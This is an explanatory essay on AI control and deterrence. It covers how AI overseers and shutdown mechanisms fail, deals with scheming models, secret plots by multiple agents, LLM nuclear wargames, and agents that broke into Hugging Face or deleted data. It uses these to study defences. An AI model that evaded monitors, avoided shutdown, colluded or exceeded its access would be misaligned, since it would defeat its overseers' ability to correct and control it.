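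The FAR.AI essay argues that the danger depends on whether the main system has a reason to fool the checker. It rates the risk as high when the checker's score is the main system's reward, as in debate, and lower when the main system only imitates people or when developers use the checker for a final inspection. *Embedded Agency* notes that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization don't appear until that optimization is powerful enough, so early tests may miss these problems.

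*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether larger models will make better overseers. The researchers attacked language models of different sizes on several classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. When trained on examples of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power. Attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often, even against models with this training.

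Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained more than defenders from extra computing power in all the models they studied. But they also found signs that training larger models against attacks might give defenders the advantage in the long run. These results are evidence against assuming that an overseer becomes hard to fool just by becoming more capable, but training it specifically to resist attacks might still help.

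### How each measure fails

The entries below assume that designers have otherwise applied each measure correctly.

| Measure | If the agent is stronger than assumed | If the agent is weaker than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions with gaps | Fails if the agent finds a gap | Usually holds |
| Approval by predicted people | Holds if the predictions are accurate | Fails as prediction errors multiply |
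| Deference from uncertainty | Agent defers less, which is harmless only if its beliefs are accurate | Fails if the agent is overconfident or has the wrong reward function |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Fails if the agent can avoid the button | Holds |
| Safe interruptibility | Fails if the agent plans around future interruptions | No guarantee while the agent is still learning |
| Quantilizer that picks whole plans | Holds | Holds if the agent can sample accurately from a trusted distribution |
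| Original AI debate | Holds if both debaters are perfect | Fails if the honest debater can't find the flaw |
| Prover-estimator debate | Fails if the prover is much stronger than the estimator | Holds on average against false arguments, but may reject true ones |
| AI overseer | Fails if the agent can find the overseer's weaknesses | May still fail if a simple trick works |

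## Are inconsistent agents harder to predict, deter or bargain with?

Threats and agreements only work on an agent that responds to them sensibly. Even a perfect optimizer with a harmful goal would notice when a penalty made its plan a bad one, or when an offer was better than a fight. An inconsistent agent may choose differently each time it faces the same choice, so it might not respond sensibly to either.

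### Predicting results and predicting moves

You can safely predict that the best chess program will beat you, even though you can't predict its every move. If you could, you would play as well as it does. Similarly, someone who knows an ideal optimizer's goal and options can predict that it will get the best result available, even without knowing how. Knowing the goal is less helpful for predicting an inconsistent agent, which might get that result, miss it or do something that serves no goal at all.

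This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because developers are often unsure what their agents' goals are. Even a correct forecast of what an agent will achieve may leave out the harm it does along the way. If you know only that a perfect agent wants to make money, you can predict that it will get rich but not which laws it will break.

Inconsistent agents can also be predictable on average. An agent that makes random, independent errors in 1% of its tasks will make about 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. An insurer could set a price for that risk, though nobody could predict which customers the errors would harm. The forecast fails if the error rate changes with the situation, so a long record of an agent's behavior is most useful when its next task resembles its previous ones.

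### Deterring an agent that makes mistakes

In economics, *quantal response* means choosing better options more often than worse ones, but not always choosing the best. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this idea to games in which every player makes such errors and expects the others to make them too. In a common version, an agent chooses action *a* with probability

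*P*(*a*) = e^(*λU*(*a*)) / [sum of e^(*λU*(*b*)) over every available action *b*].

*U* is the action's expected utility and *λ* is the agent's precision. If *λ* is 0, the agent picks at random. As *λ* rises, it picks the best option more reliably. McKelvey and Palfrey show that behaviour then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose an agent that attacks is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 30, and doing nothing is worth 0. The attack is worth −10 on average, so a perfect agent never attacks. An agent with a precision of 0.5 attacks about 0.7% of the time, and one with a precision of 0.1 attacks about 27% of the time. Doubling the penalty from 30 to 60 lowers the average value of an attack to −25, and the agent with a precision of 0.1 then attacks about 8% of the time.

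| Precision | Chance of attack with no penalty | With a penalty of 30 | With a penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 27% | 8% |
| 0 (random) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any penalty above 10 deters the perfect agent, so a designer who planned only for that agent would see no reason to set a higher one. But the designer would need a penalty of about 102 to reduce the chance of attack to 1% for the agent with a precision of 0.1. No penalty affects an agent that chooses at random, so the designer would have to remove its ability to attack. Even an agent that attacks only 0.7% of the time has about a 49% chance of attacking at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

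When there is no penalty, however, the perfect agent is the most dangerous of the four, because the others sometimes miss opportunities that would benefit them. So inconsistency increases the danger when the penalty is strong enough to deter a perfect agent, and reduces it when the penalty is weaker.

These percentages depend heavily on the formula. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that the general theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type unless researchers add further assumptions. A good fit is therefore not much evidence by itself. Someone who wanted to forecast an AI's behaviour this way would have to fix the form of the errors, estimate *λ* in some situations and test the forecast in others. (The next section covers how such models did against human attackers.)

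To deter an agent, a penalty must also depend on what the agent does. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that threatening a misaligned AI with legal sanctions would add little deterrence, because the AI already expects its owners to switch it off or reprogram it. Suppose the agent in the example expects to lose 30 unless it attacks successfully. Doing nothing is then worth −30, while attacking is still worth −10. A perfect agent attacks every time, and one with a precision of 0.1 attacks 88% of the time.

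### When it helps to seem mad

An inconsistent agent may also be better at making threats. During the Cold War, Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling considered how a leader could make a threat of nuclear war believable when carrying it out would be ruinous for both sides. One answer was to seem irrational. Schelling wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations" (quoted in McManus 2019, *Revisiting the Madman Theory*). Richard Nixon called his own version the Madman Theory, and hoped North Vietnam would believe he might do anything to end the war. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice.

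In a quantal response model, inconsistency could make an agent's threats more credible. Suppose that carrying out a threat would lower the agent's payoff by 20. A perfect optimizer would never do it, but an agent with a precision of 0.1 would do it about 12% of the time. If an opponent would gain 10 by defying the agent but lose 100 if the agent carried out the threat, the expected loss from defiance is about 12. That is more than the gain, so the opponent does better to give in.

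McManus argues that whether a reputation for madness helps a leader depends on the kind of madness. Some leaders calculate rationally but have extreme preferences, while others sometimes act without weighing the consequences. Extreme preferences about a single issue should help a leader most, because opponents can concede that issue and expect peace. A leader who is extreme about everything will probably make more demands later, so opponents may prefer to fight at once. A leader who lashes out only when provoked may benefit from this reputation, but one who might attack at any time gives opponents little reason to comply. For example, if such a leader attacks 30% of the countries that defy him and 28% of those that obey, obedience reduces the risk by only two percentage points.

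McManus illustrates these types with Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi, but says that other factors also affected the outcomes. In her statistical study, *Crazy like a Fox*, she measured leaders' reputations from news reports and found that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis starts. She later corrected a coding error that had affected all the main regressions, but most of the changes left her conclusions intact.

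The evidence therefore gives an AI little reason to seem mad. A threat works only if people believe they won't be attacked if they comply. If people thought an AI might attack no matter what they did, they would have good reason to shut it down before it made any demands.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems a reason to keep the peace. They argue that under current law, humans and a misaligned AI with human-level abilities would probably be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and the opponent gets 0.

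A legal right not to be switched off would probably not solve this. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more capable, and it would help those systems only by making people worse off. A single peace treaty would fail too, because after a successful attack no one would be left to sue over the breach.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, such as computing power for a cure for a disease. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 7 for each side, peace is worth more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Each side still has to expect the other to keep the peace, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

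Trade can continue only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think trade could last longer than many expect, because even an AI better than people at everything might gain by paying them for some tasks so that it could spend its own time on more valuable ones.

An inconsistent partner makes trade less attractive. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to one side and a decisive attack now would be worth 50. If the other side has a 1% chance each year of breaking the peace by mistake, peace lasts about 100 years on average, so trade is worth about 100 and is the better choice. At 5%, peace lasts about 20 years, so attacking is better. A perfectly rational agent may therefore attack because it expects its partner to blunder. This could apply to an AI dealing with people or to people dealing with an AI.

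### Paying AI systems to reveal themselves

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking over the world. They suggest paying these systems to admit that they are misaligned and to cooperate. Shlegeris adds in *Linkpost making deals with early schemers* that an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want to accept such a deal.

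Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0 and the deal is worth 10. A perfect reasoner accepts the deal if its chance of success is below 10%. Weaker AI systems are therefore easier to bargain with, provided that they know they are weak. An AI that has a 1% chance of success but believes it has a 20% chance will refuse the deal and attempt a takeover, which may do a lot of damage even if it fails.

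The AI must also want something that people can give it, and keep wanting it until they do. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of what an AI wants at all. If people won't deliver it for years, the AI or its successor needs some record of the agreement. The AI must also believe the promise, which is difficult because people control so much of what it sees and remembers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes this problem.

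*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term. Such deals also suit inconsistent agents, because they don't require an agent to keep the same preferences for years. An AI's promise to behave well for two years lacks this advantage, because the AI has to choose to keep it again and again.

Developers would have trouble with false confessions too. Suppose one model in ten is scheming, and half of the schemers accept payment to admit it. If 10% of the other models also claim to be scheming, whether by mistake or for the money, only about 36% of the confessions are true.

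### Why inconsistent agents make poor conspirators

Inconsistency can also give people an advantage over an agent. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each swap to an option it prefers, until it has the option it started with and less money. A perfect optimizer would never accept such a series of trades.

A plot that depends on secrecy needs every member to behave consistently. Suppose ten AI agents must keep a plot secret for 30 days, and each has a 1% chance per day of giving it away. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent for the whole period is 5%. If each agent's daily chance of giving the plot away is 0.1% instead, the chance that they all stay silent rises to 74%.

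Developers can also run a model many times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a human suspect. If a model reveals its plan in 1% of runs, 500 independent runs give a 99% chance of at least one admission. Developers could also try to divide a group of agents by rewarding the first one to report the others. If each of ten agents has an independent 5% chance of accepting, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If the agents were perfectly consistent copies that preferred the plot to the reward, all ten would refuse.

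But slips help defenders only if somebody notices them in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes conflicted with one another and left extensive records, yet they continued the attack for days.

### How consistent are language models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences that fit together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. From these choices they estimated an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ* for each outcome, so that

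*P*(chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is 1 unit better than *y* on average and both spreads are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 92% of the time. This is a kind of quantal response.

Larger models fitted the formula better. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, like A, B and C above, fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest chose the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time, so they still often failed to choose what they had seemed to prefer.

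Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked option A would look indifferent, even though its choices depended entirely on the order. Combining the answers is a reasonable way to look for underlying preferences, but it removes some of the inconsistency that matters in a negotiation, where an offer comes in one particular form.

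They also found that GPT-4o's preferences about money over time fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, as people's often do. Someone who discounts the future this way may change their mind as a reward gets closer. Suppose a payment *t* months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + *t*. A year in advance, $1,500 in month 13 is worth more than $1,000 in month 12 ($107 against $77). In month 12, the $1,000 is worth $1,000 and the $1,500 is worth only $750. An agent like this might sincerely agree to wait for the larger payment and then break the agreement.

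*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that surveys reveal stable values in language models. Surveys that try to measure which culture's values a model shares assume that its answers don't depend on the design of the test, that its views on a few issues predict its views on others, and that prompts can reliably make it represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions and concluded that the surveys have significant limitations.

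These results can be consistent with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model may have a fairly orderly average ranking even if rewording a question often changes its answer. The average is useful for predicting thousands of choices, but someone who wants an AI to keep a particular promise needs to know how it will choose on that occasion.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's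 move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude and GPT-5.2 carried out their announced actions 72–75% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemini. Gemini often described its unpredictability as an asset, but it won only 4 of its 12 games against the other models.

GPT-5.2 was the hardest model to predict at decisive moments. In games without a deadline, it usually showed restraint, and it lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating suddenly near the end. In one game, Claude was well ahead with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

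GPT-5.2 may have been consistent even though its behaviour changed. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and a country losing on the last turn has no future to protect. Someone who asked what a perfect optimizer would do might have predicted the escalation better than Claude, which studied GPT-5.2's habits.

Threats rarely deterred the models. After an opponent's nuclear threat or attack, they de-escalated only 25% of the time. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

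Payne also added accidents, which made 5–15% of nuclear-level actions more extreme than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. An agent that sometimes goes further than it means to can't safely stop one step short of catastrophe, as a perfect agent can.

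Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. He also told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and dramatic, so some of the erratic behaviour may have been role-play, although each model played both sides.

No simulation of this kind can show what a model would do if it controlled real weapons, or how human leaders would respond. Payne's game also can't test Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because the models had nothing to trade in a zero-sum game.

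## What has computer security learned from assuming a perfect attacker?

Cryptographers have assumed very capable attackers since the nineteenth century, so there is a long record of when the assumption helps. It has been most useful in mathematical proofs about encryption and less useful as a guide to what criminals do.

### Attackers who know the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military cryptography, argued that an encryption method should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, which the sender and receiver share, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated this assumption as "The enemy knows the system." The encyclopedia article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* explains that people can change a key from time to time, but changing a method already in use is difficult, and a determined enemy will learn it sooner or later.

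This assumption is conservative in the proper sense, because an enemy who knows the method can do anything that an enemy who doesn't know it can do.

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also proved that some ciphers are safe from an enemy with unlimited computing power. Suppose a bank wants to send a branch the PIN 2256, and both hold the random key 7189. The bank adds the key digit by digit, ignoring carries, and sends 9335. An eavesdropper who tries all 10,000 possible keys gets all 10,000 possible PINs, once each, and has no reason to prefer any of them. In symbols,

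P(message | intercepted text) = P(message).

But the bank must use each key only once. If it sends a second PIN, 4821, with the same key, the intercepted text is 1900. Subtracting one text from the other gives the difference between the two PINs, so a customer who knows her own PIN can work out the other one. Shannon's proof doesn't cover reused keys.

Even Shannon's attacker does not have the key. No cipher can keep a message from someone who has it, so a model in which the attacker had everything would rule out every design and be no use for choosing between them.

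### Attackers with limited access or computing power

In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network. A Dolev–Yao attacker can read, block, alter and repeat any message, but can't decrypt one without its key.

A perfect attacker would have found a flaw in most cash machine networks of the time. When a customer asked for money, the bank's computer sent the machine a message to pay. Most networks neither encrypted this message nor checked that it was genuine, so a thief could record it and replay it until the machine was empty. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that a bank's own operations staff appear to have done this in 1987. Checking who wrote the message would not be enough, since the recording is a copy of a genuine one. The machine also has to put a new number in each request and reject any reply that doesn't contain it.

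Many modern proofs limit the attacker's computing power instead. They have roughly this form:

P(*A* succeeds) ≤ *ε* for every attack program *A* that takes at most *t* steps.

Cryptographers usually prove that a scheme is secure by showing that any program that could break it quickly could also quickly solve a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve quickly. The guarantee therefore depends on that problem really being hard.

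It also depends on a realistic choice of *t*. Banks protected PINs with the Data Encryption Standard, which has about 72 quadrillion possible keys. An attacker who can try a trillion of them has about a 1 in 72,000 chance of finding the right one. But Anderson cites a study in which researchers at a Canadian bank estimated that finding one of the keys banks shared with each other would take £30,000 of specialist computer time, which organized crime could easily have afforded.

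These models limit what attackers can see or compute, but not which strategy they use. A proof about every attack program covers brilliant programs, stupid ones and ones that serve no purpose. It therefore puts an upper bound on the maximum of *H*, the most harm that any attacker in the model could do, whatever its goal or skill.

### How thieves robbed cash machines

In 1992 hundreds of customers sued British banks over cash machine withdrawals they said they had not made. They hired Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed statements from victims and searched the literature to find out how people had stolen the money.

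Makers of encryption equipment had worried most about technical attacks, such as recovering a bank's secret keys. Anderson describes many such weaknesses, but only two had led to losses, and he thinks both could just as easily count as implementation failures.

Most thefts were much simpler. A bank clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank didn't believe the customer's complaints, and the theft came to light only when the clerk felt guilty and confessed. Two men in Winchester stood in queues, watched people type their PINs and picked up discarded receipts, which showed the full account number. One make of machine paid out ten banknotes to anyone who entered a certain 14-digit test code, and one bank printed the code in its branch manual. Another institution accidentally gave all its customers the same PIN.

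Anderson concluded that the designers' threat model was "completely wrong", because they had concentrated on what could happen instead of what was likely to. They assumed that criminals would have the skills of a government signals agency. More seriously, in his view, they also assumed that banks would know how to use the equipment or would hire someone who did.

Real banks were often far from expert. Many didn't buy security modules, devices meant to keep keys away from programmers. The modules could warn a bank that someone was experimenting with its keys, but few banks wrote the software needed to act on the warnings. Branch managers who were each supposed to type in half of a key were happy to give both halves to the maintenance engineer, because they didn't like standing around while he worked.

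Confidence in the system also did harm. When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In 1985 a court convicted a teenage girl of stealing £40 from her father, but it later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error and there had been no theft.

Anderson was working for one side in a lawsuit and had to withhold some of his material for legal reasons. His cases are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of losses came from each cause. But a senior scientist at the US National Security Agency gave him some support after hearing him speak in 1993, saying that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation.

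Thieves may have left the codes alone partly because the codes were good, but many of the codes were poor. One network of more than 40 banks "scrambled" its data by adding a constant, and nobody objected for five years. If good codes were the main reason thieves preferred simpler methods, we would expect more losses where the codes were bad.

### When attackers get better

Anderson's study also contains a good argument for assuming a strong attacker. One large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the card. A thief could therefore replace the account number on his own card with someone else's and withdraw that person's money using his own PIN. Criminals took fifteen years to realize this. Crime figures from those years would not have revealed the flaw, but a designer who asked what a perfect attacker would do might have found it before the bank issued any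 cards.

Criminals' interests can change quickly too. Anderson notes that in many countries organized criminals ignored cash machines for many years, and that losses rose dramatically once they took an interest.

AI could cause a similar change by making skilled attackers cheaper. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without help from a human hacker. If criminals can run agents like these, some attacks that used to require a large expert staff will mainly require computing time. The assumption designers made in the 1980s would then be a better forecast than it was in 1993.

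Simple mistakes would matter no less if expertise became easier to get, because capable agents can find them too. The PocketOS agent, for example, found a working access token rather than breaking encryption.

### Proofs that leave out the real attack

A proof can cover every strategy in its model and still miss an attack outside that model. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes make this criticism of standard definitions in *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2013). For example, a digital signature scheme usually counts as secure if nobody can forge Alice's signature on a new message. But Bob may be able to create his own key that makes Alice's genuine signature look like his, and then claim that he wrote her message. Bob's attack is similar to Schneier's idea of painting his SmartWater on someone else's valuables.

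In *Science, Security and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot object to security claims that can't be disproved. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because the attack that would defeat it may not have happened yet. If an expert says that a precaution is necessary, people who skip it and come to no harm can't prove the expert wrong, because they may just have been lucky. A claim that a sufficiently clever AI would defeat some safeguard can't be disproved either, unless the person making it says how clever the AI has to be and what we should see if the claim is false.

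Many machine learning researchers have studied attackers who may change an image only in ways that people can't see. Justin Gilmer and colleagues question this rule in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), because few real attackers have any reason to obey it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The rule therefore leaves researchers studying an attacker who is unrealistically good at choosing pixels but can't use the simpler methods available to a real one.

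Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that real attackers mostly beat machine learning systems with simple tricks, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. The gradients in the title are calculations that researchers use to find the most effective changes to an input.

### Volunteers in the role of the attacker

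Some researchers have directly tested the assumption of a perfect attacker, using Stackelberg games in which volunteers respond to a defender's plan. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), Pita, Jain and colleagues designed a game based on the eight terminals at Los Angeles International Airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each volunteer chose a door to rob. The volunteers knew what both sides would gain or lose at every door. Some knew nothing about the pirates' habits, some saw where the pirates had stood in 5 or 20 earlier rounds, and some saw the exact chance that each door was guarded. The main experiment used engineering students, who started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents a point. Including follow-up tests, 218 people played 2,960 games.

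One of the defender's plans came from DOBSS, the program the airport used, which assumes a perfect attacker. Another came from COBRA, which allows for an attacker who picks any door within 2.5 points of the best one. COBRA can also account for people's tendency to assume that guards are evenly spread until they see evidence otherwise. In one version of the game, with the exact chances on display, the defender lost an average of 2.19 points with the DOBSS plan and 0.33 with a COBRA plan. The DOBSS plan did even worse than one that prepared for any attacker at all.

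*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) lists the payoffs for this version and a later plan for it that allows for a fallible attacker. The table shows average results at four of the eight doors, calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Door | Perfect-attacker plan: chance of guard | Attacker's result | Defender's result | Fallible-attacker plan: chance of guard | Attacker's result | Defender's result |
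|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | −5.0 | 13% | 0.6 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 12% | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 62% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 58% | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 27% | 1.4 | −4.6 | 48% | 0.1 | −2.7 |

Under the perfect-attacker plan, six of the eight doors are equally good for the attacker, and the plan relies on the attacker choosing door 7, which is best for the defender. Only 12.5% of Pita and colleagues' volunteers chose it. An attacker who chooses door 8 hasn't made a mistake, but the defender does about 5 points worse. Door 1 has no guard and a certain prize of 1 point. An attacker who chooses it because they prefer a sure thing gives up about 0.4 points on average, and the defender loses 5.

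The fallible-attacker plan makes door 3 much more attractive than any other. The defender has little to lose there, and even careless attackers may notice that door 3 is their best choice. Against a perfect attacker, however, the plan leaves the defender with −0.6 points instead of 0.4.

Pita and colleagues chose three of their four sets of payoffs so that small errors by the attacker could hurt the defender. In one of these, the DOBSS plan did significantly better than every other plan in the main experiment when volunteers knew the exact chances. A COBRA plan with a new setting later averaged slightly better, −1.35 against −1.50, but was tested on a separate group of 40 people. In the fourth set, which was zero-sum, allowing for the attacker's errors didn't change the plan, as the theory predicts. Allowing for limited information still helped when volunteers had seen only five rounds.

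Yang and colleagues ran a larger test online, with seven sets of payoffs, ten plans for each, and at least 80 people playing every game. Plans based on quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always, did significantly better than the DOBSS plan in six of the seven cases, with no significant difference in the other. The quantal response plans also beat the plan for any attacker in all seven. Assuming a perfect attacker was therefore too optimistic for the defender, though assuming an attacker who might do anything was too pessimistic.

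The DOBSS prediction of which door people would choose was wrong 67% of the time. A random guess would be wrong 87.5% of the time, so assuming a perfect attacker gave a poor forecast but not a useless one. Quantal response gave the same door the highest probability, so it was wrong just as often, but it also predicted fairly well how many people would choose each of the other doors.

A defender who cares only about the worst outcome would rank the plans differently. The plan designed for any attacker usually had the best worst case, followed by the quantal response plans. The plans designed for the most skilful attacker, who always chooses the best door, had the worst.

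People also made some mistakes more often than others. In two other games, more than 10% of the volunteers chose the door with the fewest guards, even though its prize was only 1 point. After Yang and colleagues adjusted the plan to guard that door about a third of the time, nobody chose it.

### Plans that limit the cost of mistakes

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues tried to avoid predicting people's mistakes. Their method, MATCH, limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to some multiple of the attacker's own loss. If the multiple is 1 and the attacker loses 0.4 points through a mistake, the defender can't lose more than 0.4. Under the perfect-attacker plan in the table, the defender loses 5.4 points from a mistake of that size, the difference between the results at doors 7 and 1. MATCH did better than the quantal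 response plans, and this suggested that modelling attackers might be of little use.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model. They replaced the attacker's average gain with a simple score for each target:

score = −9.85 × chance of guard + 0.37 × prize + 0.15 × penalty.

A perfect attacker would multiply the prize and the penalty (a negative number) by their probabilities and add the results, but people seem to weigh the three numbers more crudely. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from only 33 people playing 10 games, then tested the model on 100 other sets of payoffs. Its predictions fitted people's choices in 51% of these sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. The plan based on the model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games and significantly worse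 in one.

Online workers playing for small sums may be poor substitutes for terrorists, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts played more rationally than the online workers, but the plan designed for fallible attackers still beat the one designed for a perfect attacker. Altogether, 547 people played 11,102 games in the study.

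Even the experts were playing a short game with no risk of prison or death. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory conditions and participants will differ from those in real attacks. Real attackers may also learn that a plan relies on common mistakes and stop making them, so a defender who uses such a plan should also check how much they would lose to a perfect attacker.

The cryptographers and the airport both assumed a perfect attacker. The cryptographers proved a limit on the harm from any possible attack, but the airport's plan relied on the attacker choosing his best option. AI safeguards that only make harmful actions unattractive have the same weakness.

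### How an AI differs from a burglar

A bank can safely assume that someone using a forged card wants money, but an AI system may not want to defeat its safeguards and can do harm even if it doesn't. Some of the disputed withdrawals also involved no thief. Anderson guessed that errors affected about one cash machine transaction in 10,000. At that rate, a customer who used a machine every week for 50 years would have roughly a one in four chance of being affected.

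Developers also influence an AI's goals. Cryptographers can't train eavesdroppers to respect people's privacy, so they rely on encryption. AI developers can try to train a system that won't attack them, and if they succeed, they need less protection from it. But they can also train an attacker by accident, for instance by rewarding a system for high scores however it gets them.

In some ways an AI agent is more like a bank's own employee than an outside code-breaker, because its users give it access to their systems. Anderson reports that banks in the English-speaking world dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, many of them for petty theft. One well-run bank kept its losses down by requiring two people to handle new cards and PINs. When a manager abolished the rule to cut costs, losses rose tenfold. Companies could require two AI agents to approve a dangerous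 action, but two copies of the same model are more likely than two clerks to share a fault.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to AI. Designers should assume that an AI may know how its safeguards work, since it may have read about them. But false beliefs can make an AI agent more dangerous, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas an eavesdropper's false beliefs about a cipher don't threaten the cipher.

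Cryptographers can also state an attacker's limits more precisely. They can point to a particular mathematical problem and to decades of failed attempts to solve it quickly. AI developers have no comparable evidence that a model won't think of a certain plan, so they have less reason to assume it won't.

Finally, security engineers can often repair a system after someone breaks into it. A thief in New York stole over $80,000 using discarded receipts several years before the Winchester case, yet the bank that was the main British victim kept printing full account numbers until mid-1992, when Anderson demonstrated the fraud on television. The bank could withstand the losses during that delay because each theft was small and it could repay its customers. AI developers have had second chances too. Railway, for example, closed the gap that let an agent immediately delete PocketOS's data. But if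 an AI's first successful attack could do irreversible damage, its developers would have to find the weakness beforehand, and they would have more reason than a bank to plan for an attacker better than any they had seen.

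## When is a worst-case bound too loose to be useful?

A worst-case bound can show designers that a design is safe to use, if the bound is low enough, or help them choose between designs. Suppose a company will use an AI agent only if the agent can't cause losses above $10,000. The bound is $1 million for design A and $2 million for design B, so the company can't approve either. The bounds favour A, but B may be safer, because the largest possible loss might actually be $900,000 for A and $5,000 for B.

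An opponent that can do anything can do the same harm under every design, so the worst-case bounds don't rank the designs. To get a useful bound, designers have to assume some limits on what the opponent can do.

### Limits on a superintelligence

Some of these limits might come from physics. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson imagine an AI that has unlimited computing power and memory but must obey the laws of nature. They argue that it still couldn't predict everything, because many systems are *chaotic*, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially. For example, weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

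More intelligence doesn't help much in predicting a chaotic system. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. A forecaster who measures today's weather 1,000 times as precisely gains only about 10 days of useful forecast, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring a million times as precisely gains about 20 days. Quantum effects also limit how precise any measurement can be. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, which might make people harder to manipulate, but they say these questions are partly unsolved.

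A commenter on their essay replies that an agent may not need to predict a system it can control. An expert pinball player, for example, keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is most chaotic. Another commenter adds that chaos can make a system easier to steer, since a tiny push may have a large effect later. A third objects that steering this way requires the agent to keep watching and correcting, and that agents who react faster could undo its work. One commenter points out that people already manipulate each other without being superintelligent.

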